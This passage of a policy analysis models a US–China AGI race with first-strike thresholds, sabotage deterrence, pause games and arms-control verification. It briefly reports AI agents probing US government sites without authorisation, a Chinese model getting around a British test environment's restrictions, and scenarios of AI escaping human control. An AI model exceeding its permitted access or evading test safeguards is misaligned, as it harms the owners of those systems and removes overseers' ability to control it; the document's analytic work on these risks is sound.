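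Schelling described this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the man would be glad to let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows that the other is thinking this, which gives both another reason to shoot.

Suppose a state loses *F* if it strikes first and *S* if its rival strikes it first, with *S* the larger, and loses nothing if neither attacks. If it thinks the chance of being attacked is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *pS*. It does better to strike when *pS* is greater than *F*, or

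*p* > *F*/*S*.

If both sides have secure second-strike forces, striking first hardly reduces the damage. With *F* at 95 and *S* at 100, a government should strike only if it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike could destroy much of the rival's arsenal, *F* might fall to 60, which would lower the threshold to 60 percent.

The lower threshold is dangerous partly because each side knows that the other has it too. Suppose two governments in a crisis each see a 30 percent chance that the other has already decided to attack. If the other has not decided to attack, each sees a 50 percent chance that a false alarm will convince it that it is 70 percent likely to be hit. At a threshold of 95 percent, that alarm would not make the other side strike, so the chance of being attacked stays at 30 percent. At a threshold of 60 percent, it would, so the chance of being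 attacked rises to 30 percent plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 percent. Because this exceeds the 60 percent threshold, both governments should now strike, even though neither has had an alarm.

A leader and a trailing state would usually face different thresholds for striking first. Better tracking and missile defence would lower the leader's losses from striking first (*F*), because fewer warheads would reach it in retaliation. The trailing state could not disarm the leader, so its own *F* would stay close to its losses from being struck first (*S*), and striking first would save it little. The danger for the trailing state is that the leader might be tempted to strike first.

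But a trailing state may also expect to lose something by waiting in peace, as it does when its position is declining. If that loss is *L*, and a first strike would end the decline, the threshold becomes (*F* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*). With *S* at 100, it changes as follows:

| Loss from waiting in peace, *L* | Threshold if *F* = 95 | Threshold if *F* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% |
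| 50 | 90% | 20% |

A government that expected to lose half of everything it valued would still wait in most crises if striking first did not protect it. If striking first did protect it, a one-in-five suspicion would be enough to make it strike. Secure forces on both sides therefore make a widening AI gap less dangerous, even if they don't narrow it.

The model leaves out a third choice, which is to launch on warning of an attack, before the attacker's missiles land. A state that cannot gain by striking first but fears losing its weapons has good reason to choose it.

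### What a fearful state does short of attacking

Building more warheads is the simplest response. If an attack destroys each warhead with probability 0.999, increasing the arsenal from 300 to 600 raises the chance that at least one survives from 26 to 45 percent. But the leader then sees twice as many weapons that could hit its own silos and cities. It may respond by building more, and if Pimpale is right about costs, it could afford to do so for longer.

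Under launch on warning, a state fires when its satellites and radars indicate an attack. This lets it use silo-based missiles that would not survive a hit, but it risks retaliating against an attack that never happened. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to register American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good system gives mostly false warnings. If the chance of a real attack on a given day were one in a million and the chance of a false alarm one in 100,000, ten out of 11 alarms would be false. The leader therefore has to worry about errors in its rival's sensors as well as the rival's intentions.

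Dispersal means sending launchers out of their garrisons and submarines out to sea. It is the best answer to the peacetime attack Pimpale describes, because it replaces a few known targets with many hidden ones. But a state would also disperse its forces just before striking. If China dispersed its launchers during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials could not be sure whether it was protecting them or preparing to use them, and they would know that they were about to lose their best chance of destroying them.

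A state can also arrange for retaliation if its leaders die. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's orders to launch if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to be gone. Such arrangements make an attack on the leadership much less useful, provided the other side knows about them. But they also mean that a mistake by one crew or machine could start a nuclear war, and there may be nobody left who can call it off.

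AI makes this last choice harder. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use, but it gives two arguments for doing so: fast and stealthy weapons leave less time to decide, and AI might make early warning more accurate. The argument against is that automation would itself be highly dangerous. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that these are enough to rule out automation by every nuclear power. Leaders who have ten minutes to decide will be under pressure to automate more of the decision.

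China is already taking some of these steps. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030, and reported that it was working towards launching on warning. Russia has several thousand warheads and is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to bypass missile defences and reach distant ports.

Neither Russia nor China has given AI as the reason for its nuclear build-up. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence, and Fearon also connects it with America's withdrawal from the treaty that had limited such defences. Beijing says only that it keeps the minimum force it needs. Satellite pictures revealed hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI central to the rivalry, so fear of AGI is unlikely to have started the expansion. Both states were already worried about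 systems that could find or shoot down their missiles. An American lead in AI would make those worries more pressing, and both states might respond well before the United States had such systems working.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

The leader can try to make an attack on its AI projects less attractive, and Mueller groups its options into three approaches: protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. In the earlier formula for the value of sabotage, protection lowers the chance of success, threats raise the harm from reprisal, and reassurance lowers the value of each month of delay.

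The open cyberattack in that example was worth 24 to a trailing state that valued each month at 10. If the leader's defences cut its chance of success from 60 to 20 percent, the attack would be worth nothing. Covert sabotage is harder to discourage. With the same 20 percent chance of success, it would still be worth 4.5, because the saboteur risks so little. Mueller argues that this is true of defence in general, since even a tiny chance of success can justify an attack if its downsides are small enough. The leader also has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed.

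Protective measures backfire if the trailing state takes them for preparation. If the leader moves its data centres underground and stops publishing about its models, Chinese officials may conclude that it is close to a breakthrough, and that each month is now worth 30 to them instead of 10. The open cyberattack would then be worth 24 again, as much as before the leader spent money on protection. Mueller's approach also includes striking the rival's means of attack before it can use them, which would confirm Beijing's worst suspicions.

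Some kinds of protection alarm a rival much less than others. Spare transformers, backup sites and copies of important data make an attack less useful, and the leader can show them openly. Mueller notes that most such measures give the leader little offensive power. Hiding a project, by contrast, removes the evidence a nervous rival needs to stay calm.

Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks. A missile strike big enough to cripple American AI would risk nuclear war, and everyone would know who had launched it. Small attacks are harder to deter, since nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run. Replying in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race would gladly lose its own AI projects if the leader lost its projects too. In the example, covert sabotage stops being worthwhile once the damage from a reprisal rises from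 5 to 50. If the leader doubled its chance of identifying the saboteur, from 30 to 60 percent, damage of 25 would be enough. Mueller considers better attribution desirable without reservation, and it is one of the few measures that threaten only a state that attacks.

To carry out its threats, the leader needs forces that can strike the trailing state, and these look the same whether it means to retaliate or to attack first. Clear red lines make a threat more believable, but a rival can see from them how far it can safely go. The leader could also make its threats more credible by putting data centres near towns, where an attack would kill civilians and make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them far from towns, but attacking a remote data centre is less dangerous for both sides and therefore more tempting.

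The leader could weaken the trailing state's reason for attacking by sharing some technology, opening part of its work to outsiders, or stopping its officials from exaggerating what AGI will do. If the trailing state comes to think that a few months matter little, covert sabotage is the only attack still worth making. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that attacked out of desperation, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race decisively.

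Reputations change slowly, and a leader that promises restraint while racing as hard as it can will convince few foreign governments, which believe actions over words. Promises can also be broken, so rewards work best if they continue only while both sides keep their promises. Shared technology may help the rival attack, and a project left vulnerable as a gesture of goodwill is easier to sabotage. The leader therefore has to decide how much security to give up to reassure its rival.

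The most useful reassurance for a nuclear power would concern its deterrent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using controls built into AI chips to support a guarantee that a state's AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear weapons. A leading state might be more willing to promise this than to keep the whole balance of power unchanged, because it could still grow richer and stronger than its rivals. The promise would be difficult to check, since a program that finds fishing boats in satellite images is not very different from one that finds missile launchers. The leading state would also have to limit its satellites and interceptors by other means.

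The surprise-attack model suggests that the leader would also benefit from such limits, whereas Pimpale thinks only the trailing state would gain and the leader would therefore have no reason to accept them. If better tracking leads China to launch on warning, American cities are at greater risk from a Chinese computer fault. The leader then gives up some of its own safety for an advantage it may never dare to use.

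### AGI Rideout

AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, combines a resilient AI industry with ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, which works only if enough of the state's forces survive. The strategy aims to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

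Resilience in the leader's AI programme reduces what the trailing state can gain from sabotage or a preventive strike. Its effect on the leader's own behaviour may matter more. A leader that could lose its whole AI programme in one night has to react quickly to any sign of an attack. If it could recover within weeks, it can wait for better information, and its rival has less reason to fear a hasty American strike. Mazarr would combine resilience with restraint in using new AI-enabled weapons, so that other countries do not expect the United States to subjugate them.

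Rideout has weaknesses too. Nobody can stop an AI programme that can survive any attack, which undermines MAIM and removes an option that a frightened Chinese government may have been counting on. Beijing would then have to rely more on its nuclear weapons, or act before the Americans had finished making themselves resilient. Countermeasures against AI-enabled forces could also cause problems. Better protection for American ships against drones should not worry Beijing much, but a system that tracks Chinese submarines or shoots down missiles would threaten China's deterrent, even if Washington described it as purely defensive.

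The strategy would therefore calm a trailing state most if the leader could recover from attacks but left its rival's nuclear forces alone. Mazarr also wants the leader to keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, but its rival may find that hard to distinguish from racing.

### When an accident looks like an attack

These precautions assume that any attack is a state's deliberate choice. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites without authorisation that summer. If an American company's agents had entered a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing might have found it hard to believe that nobody had sent them.

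Nuclear command systems are the most dangerous place for such a mistake. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that anything resembling a cyberattack on them could set off an escalating spiral. A state planning a first strike would want to disable its rival's warning and communications systems, so an intrusion there could be an early sign of a strike. The intruder might also be a spy, a criminal or an AI agent acting outside its assigned task.

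Suppose Chinese officials discover an intruder in an early-warning network. They think they would have a 50 percent chance of finding one if the United States were preparing an attack, and a 5 percent chance if it were not. If they had put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, as in a quiet month, the discovery raises it to about 34 percent. If they had put it at 20 percent, as in a crisis, it rises to about 71 percent. That is above the 60 percent threshold for a government with vulnerable forces, which could decide to strike, but well below the 95 percent threshold for a government with secure forces, which would investigate.

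The officials would be less alarmed if they knew that stray AI agents were common. If such agents raised the chance of finding an intruder in peacetime from 5 to 20 percent, finding one during the crisis would raise the officials' estimate to only 38 percent. Companies and governments that keep these incidents secret therefore make the next one more dangerous. A prompt warning, perhaps through the AI-incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026, could help if the developer knew what its agents had done.

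A government might not learn what caused an AI or cyber incident in time to respond well. Participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, part of the series that Predd and colleagues describe, wanted fast analysis of such incidents, tougher infrastructure and a response plan, all ready before a crisis began. Even with these, Washington would have trouble persuading Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, because a government preparing an attack would say the same thing. American officials could offer the AI agent's logs as proof, but Chinese investigators would have to trust that nobody had altered them, and they might have only minutes to decide.

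## When a trailing state would accept a halt

If two governments both stopped building more powerful AI, each would have less reason to see every intrusion as an attack. A trailing state would accept such a halt only if it would do better by stopping than by racing, which depends largely on what it expects the leader to do.

### Restraint over many rounds

In the earlier example of Abraham and colleagues' game between two evenly matched countries, the better odds from accelerating added 1.6 to a country's payoff and the extra danger subtracted 1, so both accelerated.

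The RAND researchers then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and let them earn returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose first that each country has to pick one pace and keep to it. Restraint by both is then stable if

*g* × (1 − *q*)/*q* > 0.6.

The 0.6 is the net gain from accelerating alone, *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, and *g* is how much more a country earns per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. The fraction is the number of rounds the countries can expect before AGI. If *q* is 10 percent, they can expect nine rounds, and a *g* of 0.07 is enough. If *q* is 50 percent, they can expect only one, and *g* has to exceed 0.6.

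But a country that accelerates alone may well earn more in the meantime, which would make *g* negative. Restraint can then survive only if each country responds to what the other does. Suppose both hold back until one cheats, and then both accelerate permanently. A country earns 1 per round when both hold back, 0.8 when both accelerate, and 1.2 when it accelerates alone. With these invented numbers, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 60 percent. A cheater gains a head start for one round but loses the benefits of restraint in all later rounds, so cheating becomes more tempting as AGI gets closer and fewer rounds remain.

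In this game, the two countries return to even odds once both accelerate, so a country loses little by noticing cheating late. But a trailing state would have to worry that it could never catch up.

### Whether the obstacle is trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that, as advocates of racing believe, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. They argue that a race for something so powerful defeats its own purpose. A rival might go to war to stop the state from building it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if it escaped control. Even a system that stayed under control would let the few people in charge of it overpower their own government. Here they have American democracy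 in mind, but the Chinese leadership would also have reasons to fear whoever ran such a project.

If a race is that bad, the two states are in a coordination game like the one described earlier, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *h*, it expects 10*h* from holding back and 2*h* + (1 − *h*) from racing. Holding back is better if *h* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

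This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could keep the peace even if they were far from perfect. But the 11 percent depends on their assumption that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race. RAND's game also becomes one of trust when the shared danger rises from 1 to 3, but a country then has to be about 53 percent sure that its rival will hold back. The two papers differ mostly over how bad a race would be. A trailing state may also value mutual restraint less than the leader does, because it would be holding back while in second place. If restraint were worth 3 to it instead of 10, it would have to be at least 50 percent sure of its rival.

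Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened state could race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it races to build superintelligence.

### A leader and a state behind it

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two states are evenly matched. As before, a safe win is worth 1, and coming second safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose *C*. Only the winner's safety level, *s*, counts. It is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced, which matches the 15 percent risk mentioned earlier.

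If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where *Δ* is the gap in capability and *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. With a gap of 0.2 and a *σ* of 0.1, *Δ*/*σ* is 2 and the leader's chance is 88 percent. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which is 1.5 here. It raises *Δ*/*σ* to 3.5 if the leader races alone and lowers it to 0.5 if the trailing state does. The leader's chance of winning is then 97 percent or 62 percent.

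The next table gives each state's chances if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

| | Safe win if it pauses | Safe win if it races | Disaster if it pauses | Disaster if it races | It pauses if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, rival pauses | 88.1% | 82.5% | 0% | 14.6% | any value |
| Leader, rival races | 62.2% | 74.9% | 5.7% | 15% | 1.35 |
| Trailing state, leader pauses | 11.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 5.7% | 3.56 |
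| Trailing state, leader races | 2.9% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 15% | 16.4 |

A trailing state that races against a pausing leader adds about 20 percentage points to its chance of a safe win and nearly 6 points to the chance of a disaster. The gamble is worthwhile unless a disaster would be more than 3.56 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader gains less by racing and puts more at risk. If the trailing state pauses, racing even lowers the leader's chance of a safe win, because the leader would probably have won anyway.

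Two formulas produce the four thresholds. If *R* is the rival's chance of winning at equal pace, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*R*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)*R*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

When *C* is 1, both states race, and the chance of a disaster is 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. When *C* is 2.5, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, which they call Subversion. The chance of a disaster falls to 5.7 percent because only the trailing state can now cause one, and it will probably lose. When *C* is 5, both states pause, which they call Safe Harmony.

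The fourth outcome, Trust, is the dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. It appears only when the two states are close:

| Gap | Leader's chance at equal pace | Trailing state joins a pausing leader if *C* exceeds | Leader pauses against a racing rival if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.56 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 4.09 | any value |

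When neither state is ahead, whether a state halts depends on its trust that the other will halt too, for any *C* from 1.59 to 8.86. At a gap of 0.1 the range narrows to 2.79 to 4.31, and beyond a gap of about 0.13 it disappears. A state well behind may therefore race even if it is certain that the leader has stopped, because the pause is its best chance to overtake, and reassuring it about the leader's good faith would not help.

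### What could change its mind

Sharing the benefits of a win would help more. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a win, *W* would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the trailing state's threshold for joining a pausing leader would drop from 3.56 to about 2.19. At a *C* of 2.5, the trailing state would then pause, but only if it believed the leader's promise to share. If Beijing thought Washington had only an even chance of keeping that promise, the effective *W* would be 0.85 and the threshold about 2.88, so China would still race. The leader could partly avoid this problem by sharing medicines, chips or access to its models during the halt, before anyone had won.

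Uncertainty about the technology also makes a halt easier for a trailing state to accept. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 1.57, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

The estimate of 15 percent matters at least as much as *C*. In the model, *s* determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. But if Chinese officials thought racing brought the same speed with only a 2 percent risk, they would join a halt only if a disaster were about 33 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A government that believed humanity might die out could still consider a disaster that bad, but one that imagined a very bad industrial accident would not.

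In the suicide-region paper, the severity of a catastrophe cancelled out because the rival was sure to deploy an equally unsafe AGI if a state waited. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because a state's own pause can prevent a disaster. If the leader has paused, a trailing state that races creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the severity counts in full. If the leader is racing, a pause by the trailing state lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to 14.6 percent and cuts that state's chance of a safe win by more than two thirds. The severity, *C*, then almost cancels out, which is why the last threshold is as high as 16.4.

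Several things missing from the model could change these thresholds. The states in the model choose only once. If they could choose repeatedly, Roussel and colleagues would expect them to pause until further safety work was worth less than a head start. The researchers suspect that additional players would make a halt harder, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. The model also leaves out the option of continuing development with more precautions, and the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence after the race. It doesn't include elections either, although a president facing one within four years may not act on the country's long-term interest.

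Both states also put the same value on *C*. If the United States put it at 5 and China at 2.5, the United States would pause, but China would race however much Americans feared AI.

### The fear of being frozen in second place

In this model, one state still wins after a pause. If both states pause, the leader wins 88 percent of the time, with less risk of disaster along the way. When *W* is 1, a trailing state that agrees to pause accepts a 12 percent chance of winning and will probably end up with nothing, so it agrees only because a disaster would be worse.

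A lasting halt with no winner would suit a trailing state much better. Suppose such a halt is worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that breaks it has the chances shown in the first table. Breaking the halt would be worth at most 0.32 to the trailing state, even if it didn't mind a disaster, so it would keep to the halt at any *C*. The leader, however, would be tempted to break it unless *C* was above about 2.2. A trailing state therefore has reason to want a long halt, but a leader has reason to want a short one that it can end while still ahead.

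Whether a lasting halt was worth that much to the trailing state would depend on the terms. If the state valued the halt at only 0.25, perhaps because the leader kept its better models and its chip controls, it would cheat whenever *C* was below about 1.25.

China might ask for a ceiling on capability instead of a date for everyone to stop. It could then keep working until it matched the best American models, and it would probably insist on counting models that American companies use only internally. It would also want relief from chip controls, because the United States has much more computing power and could pull ahead quickly if the agreement broke down. Washington would object that both demands would take away the lead it was using to stay safe.

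### Looking inside a rival's laboratories

Research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which Katzke and Futerman discuss, explains why states so rarely agree to limit weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they endanger the state they are inspecting. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Arms control works best if inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and if the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy and armed forces. AI meets neither condition, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

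They consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency a mistake for this reason. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. But to check what an AI model can do and how a state uses it, inspectors would probably need to see the model's algorithms and training data and the state's plans for using it, which could reveal commercial secrets and weaknesses in the country's defences.

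American companies may have more to lose from inspections than Chinese ones, because a trailing state that hopes to copy the leader's methods would gain valuable secrets by sending inspectors into American laboratories. China would also have to worry that inspectors might find out how its armed forces use AI, or discover that its models were further behind than it wanted anyone to know.

Katzke and Futerman start from the same theory but are much more hopeful. They agree that nobody could control AI in general, but think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on what it was building. A state could keep its military AI at other sites, where inspectors would not go.

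The two views are compatible up to a point. A limit on the size of training runs would be much less intrusive to verify than a limit on what models may do, because inspectors would count chips and measure electricity rather than examine the models. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a limit on training runs would become harder to enforce if developers could spread training over many small sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Chinese laboratories have had years of practice at doing more with fewer chips, so the United States would have reason to fear that China was best able to cheat under an agreement verified only by counting chips.

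Katzke and Futerman would combine several imperfect methods: satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Suppose the first three each have a 40 percent chance of revealing a secret project, and chip controls have a 50 percent chance. If the methods worked independently, at least one would reveal the project 89 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if they tended to fail together, as they might against a project run entirely on smuggled chips in small buildings.

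Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious step than a halt, in which a cartel of leading states and companies would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it a digital watermark or running it on separate hardware and networks. They point out that governments have made military technology recognisable before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

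The cartel could make later limits on AI possible, though it would not slow AI down itself. It would also treat some trailing states differently from others. China would probably have to be a member for the cartel to work, and would help write the rules. To buy the members' military AI, a country further behind would have to accept rules that others had written.

### When inspectors catch a cheat

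Detection is useful only if it leads to a response. In Roussel and colleagues' game, with a gap of 0.2 and a *C* of 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.12 to the trailing state. Cheating would be worth 0.26 if nobody noticed, and −0.05 if the leader found out in time and raced too. The trailing state therefore keeps to the agreement if its chance of being caught is more than about 46 percent.

At a *C* of 2.5, a chance of about 13 percent would be enough, because a race between the two states would be so much worse. But the leader would then prefer to keep pausing, because racing would lower its expected payoff from 0.48 to 0.37, and the trailing state can work this out. The leader's threat to start racing again therefore becomes less convincing the more it fears losing control of AI.

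The leader would need a way to punish violations of the halt without building dangerous AI, such as cutting off chips. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argued in TIME that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. That would turn a halt into a version of MAIM with a clearer threshold for attack and the same danger of a wider war. A trailing state would also have to consider how it could punish the leader, since returning to the race would hardly change the leader's chances.

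A public promise to stop would do much less. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states could change a government's calculation when it believes its survival is at stake. But they expect trust to grow if each side sees the other keeping the agreement. Abraham and colleagues also consider inspections essential.

### How dangerous Beijing thinks AI is

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger of losing control, which would make a halt more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety in 2023, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park that year. Most of this evidence concerns Western countries, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. In their model, the trailing state needs the most convincing.

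Some evidence suggests that Beijing takes the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a safety framework issued in 2024 under China's internet regulator warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. A month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

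In mid-November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

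Other officials have different priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in September that did not mention extinction. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen worried mainly that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight.

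These statements can all be sincere. A government may think that losing control would be terrible but that good regulation makes it unlikely, which in the model means a high *C* and a low risk. It may also expect the United States to race whatever China does, in which case even a *C* of 10 would not make it stop. However, Chinese leaders apparently doubt that AGI will decide the balance of power, which means a smaller *W* and makes a halt easier to accept.

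Chinese companies have shown little sign of stopping. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

### American calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all spoke in favour of moderating the pace of frontier AI. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government sites, the Associated Press reported. The company, rather than Washington, made that decision in response to failures of its own systems, and it meant to resume once it had better safeguards. The pause therefore only superficially resembles the outcome in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

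Beijing treated the calls as an attempt to keep China in second place. A China Daily editorial quoted by CNA called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing its guest list. Global Times described Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman criticised fearmongering and said all parties should promote AI's development together.

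Chinese state media have their own reasons to attack American companies, but their suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible while they slowed down. A trailing state has most reason to refuse a short pause like this, which would end with the leader still ahead. Some of the criticism does leave room for a bargain. China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global, so Beijing might be more receptive to one it had helped design.

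Anthropic also wants independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this for its own laboratories, according to CNA, and relies instead on duties for developers, security assessments and outside testing. Each country would therefore have to persuade the other that its kind of oversight would reveal a secret project.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to hold a further exchange by November. Neither text limits what anyone may build. The American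 text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Talks of this kind could still make a halt more likely. The RAND researchers think that a halt requires each country to fear the danger and to know that the other fears it too. Officials are more likely to reach that point by comparing evidence about real incidents than by relying on the other country's press.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. None of the written statements released after the talks include that promise, according to VOA's *US,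 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is easy for both sides to make, because neither has to give up its place in the race. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with competition and that America "must stay ahead". Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times report. If Chinese officials believe him, they should put *W* close to 1, which makes a halt harder for them to accept. Trump also told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot". In the model, a leader that far ahead should be the most willing to pause, so his reluctance suggests that he sees much less danger in the technology than *Qiushi* does, or that he is less sure of the lead than he says.

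Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent confirmed that the government had curtailed Chinese companies' remote access, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese laboratories had stayed close partly by renting computing power abroad. If the new rule widened the gap in the example from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader could pause at any *C* with little fear of being overtaken, but the trailing state's threshold for joining the pause would rise from 3.56 to 4.09. The rule makes it safer for Washington to stop first and makes Beijing a little less likely to follow. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,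 tech disputes linger*.

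## What earlier arms races and war games show

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over the atomic bomb, which the United States had used on Japan the year before and the Soviet Union did not yet have. The four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb are the fullest example of a great power trailing in a technology that it thought might decide its future.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949

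Soviet physicists had worked on a bomb during the war, but on a small scale. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin turned this work into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists later had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they built the American one first because they knew it worked. The historian David Holloway thinks they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, so spying probably saved them about two years.

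Fuchs could not give the Soviet Union plutonium. To make it, the country needed uranium, a reactor and a chemical plant. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore and doubted that the Soviet Union had enough of its own. But Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, and Moscow then opened mines in eastern Europe that used forced labour. Advanced chips are a similar chokepoint today, but copying the Dutch machines used to make them is harder than mining ore.

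The Soviet atomic bomb programme put speed before safety. Its plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream drank from, and many of its workers received dangerous doses of radiation. The victims were Soviet citizens, so Washington had no reason to fear these shortcuts. But if a trailing state rushed its AI work and a system escaped, it could harm the leading state as well.

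Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project, but historians have found no sign that they tried to sabotage it. A trailing state that depends on the leader's discoveries has good reason not to sabotage the leader's laboratories, and Mueller suggests China might hold back for this reason.

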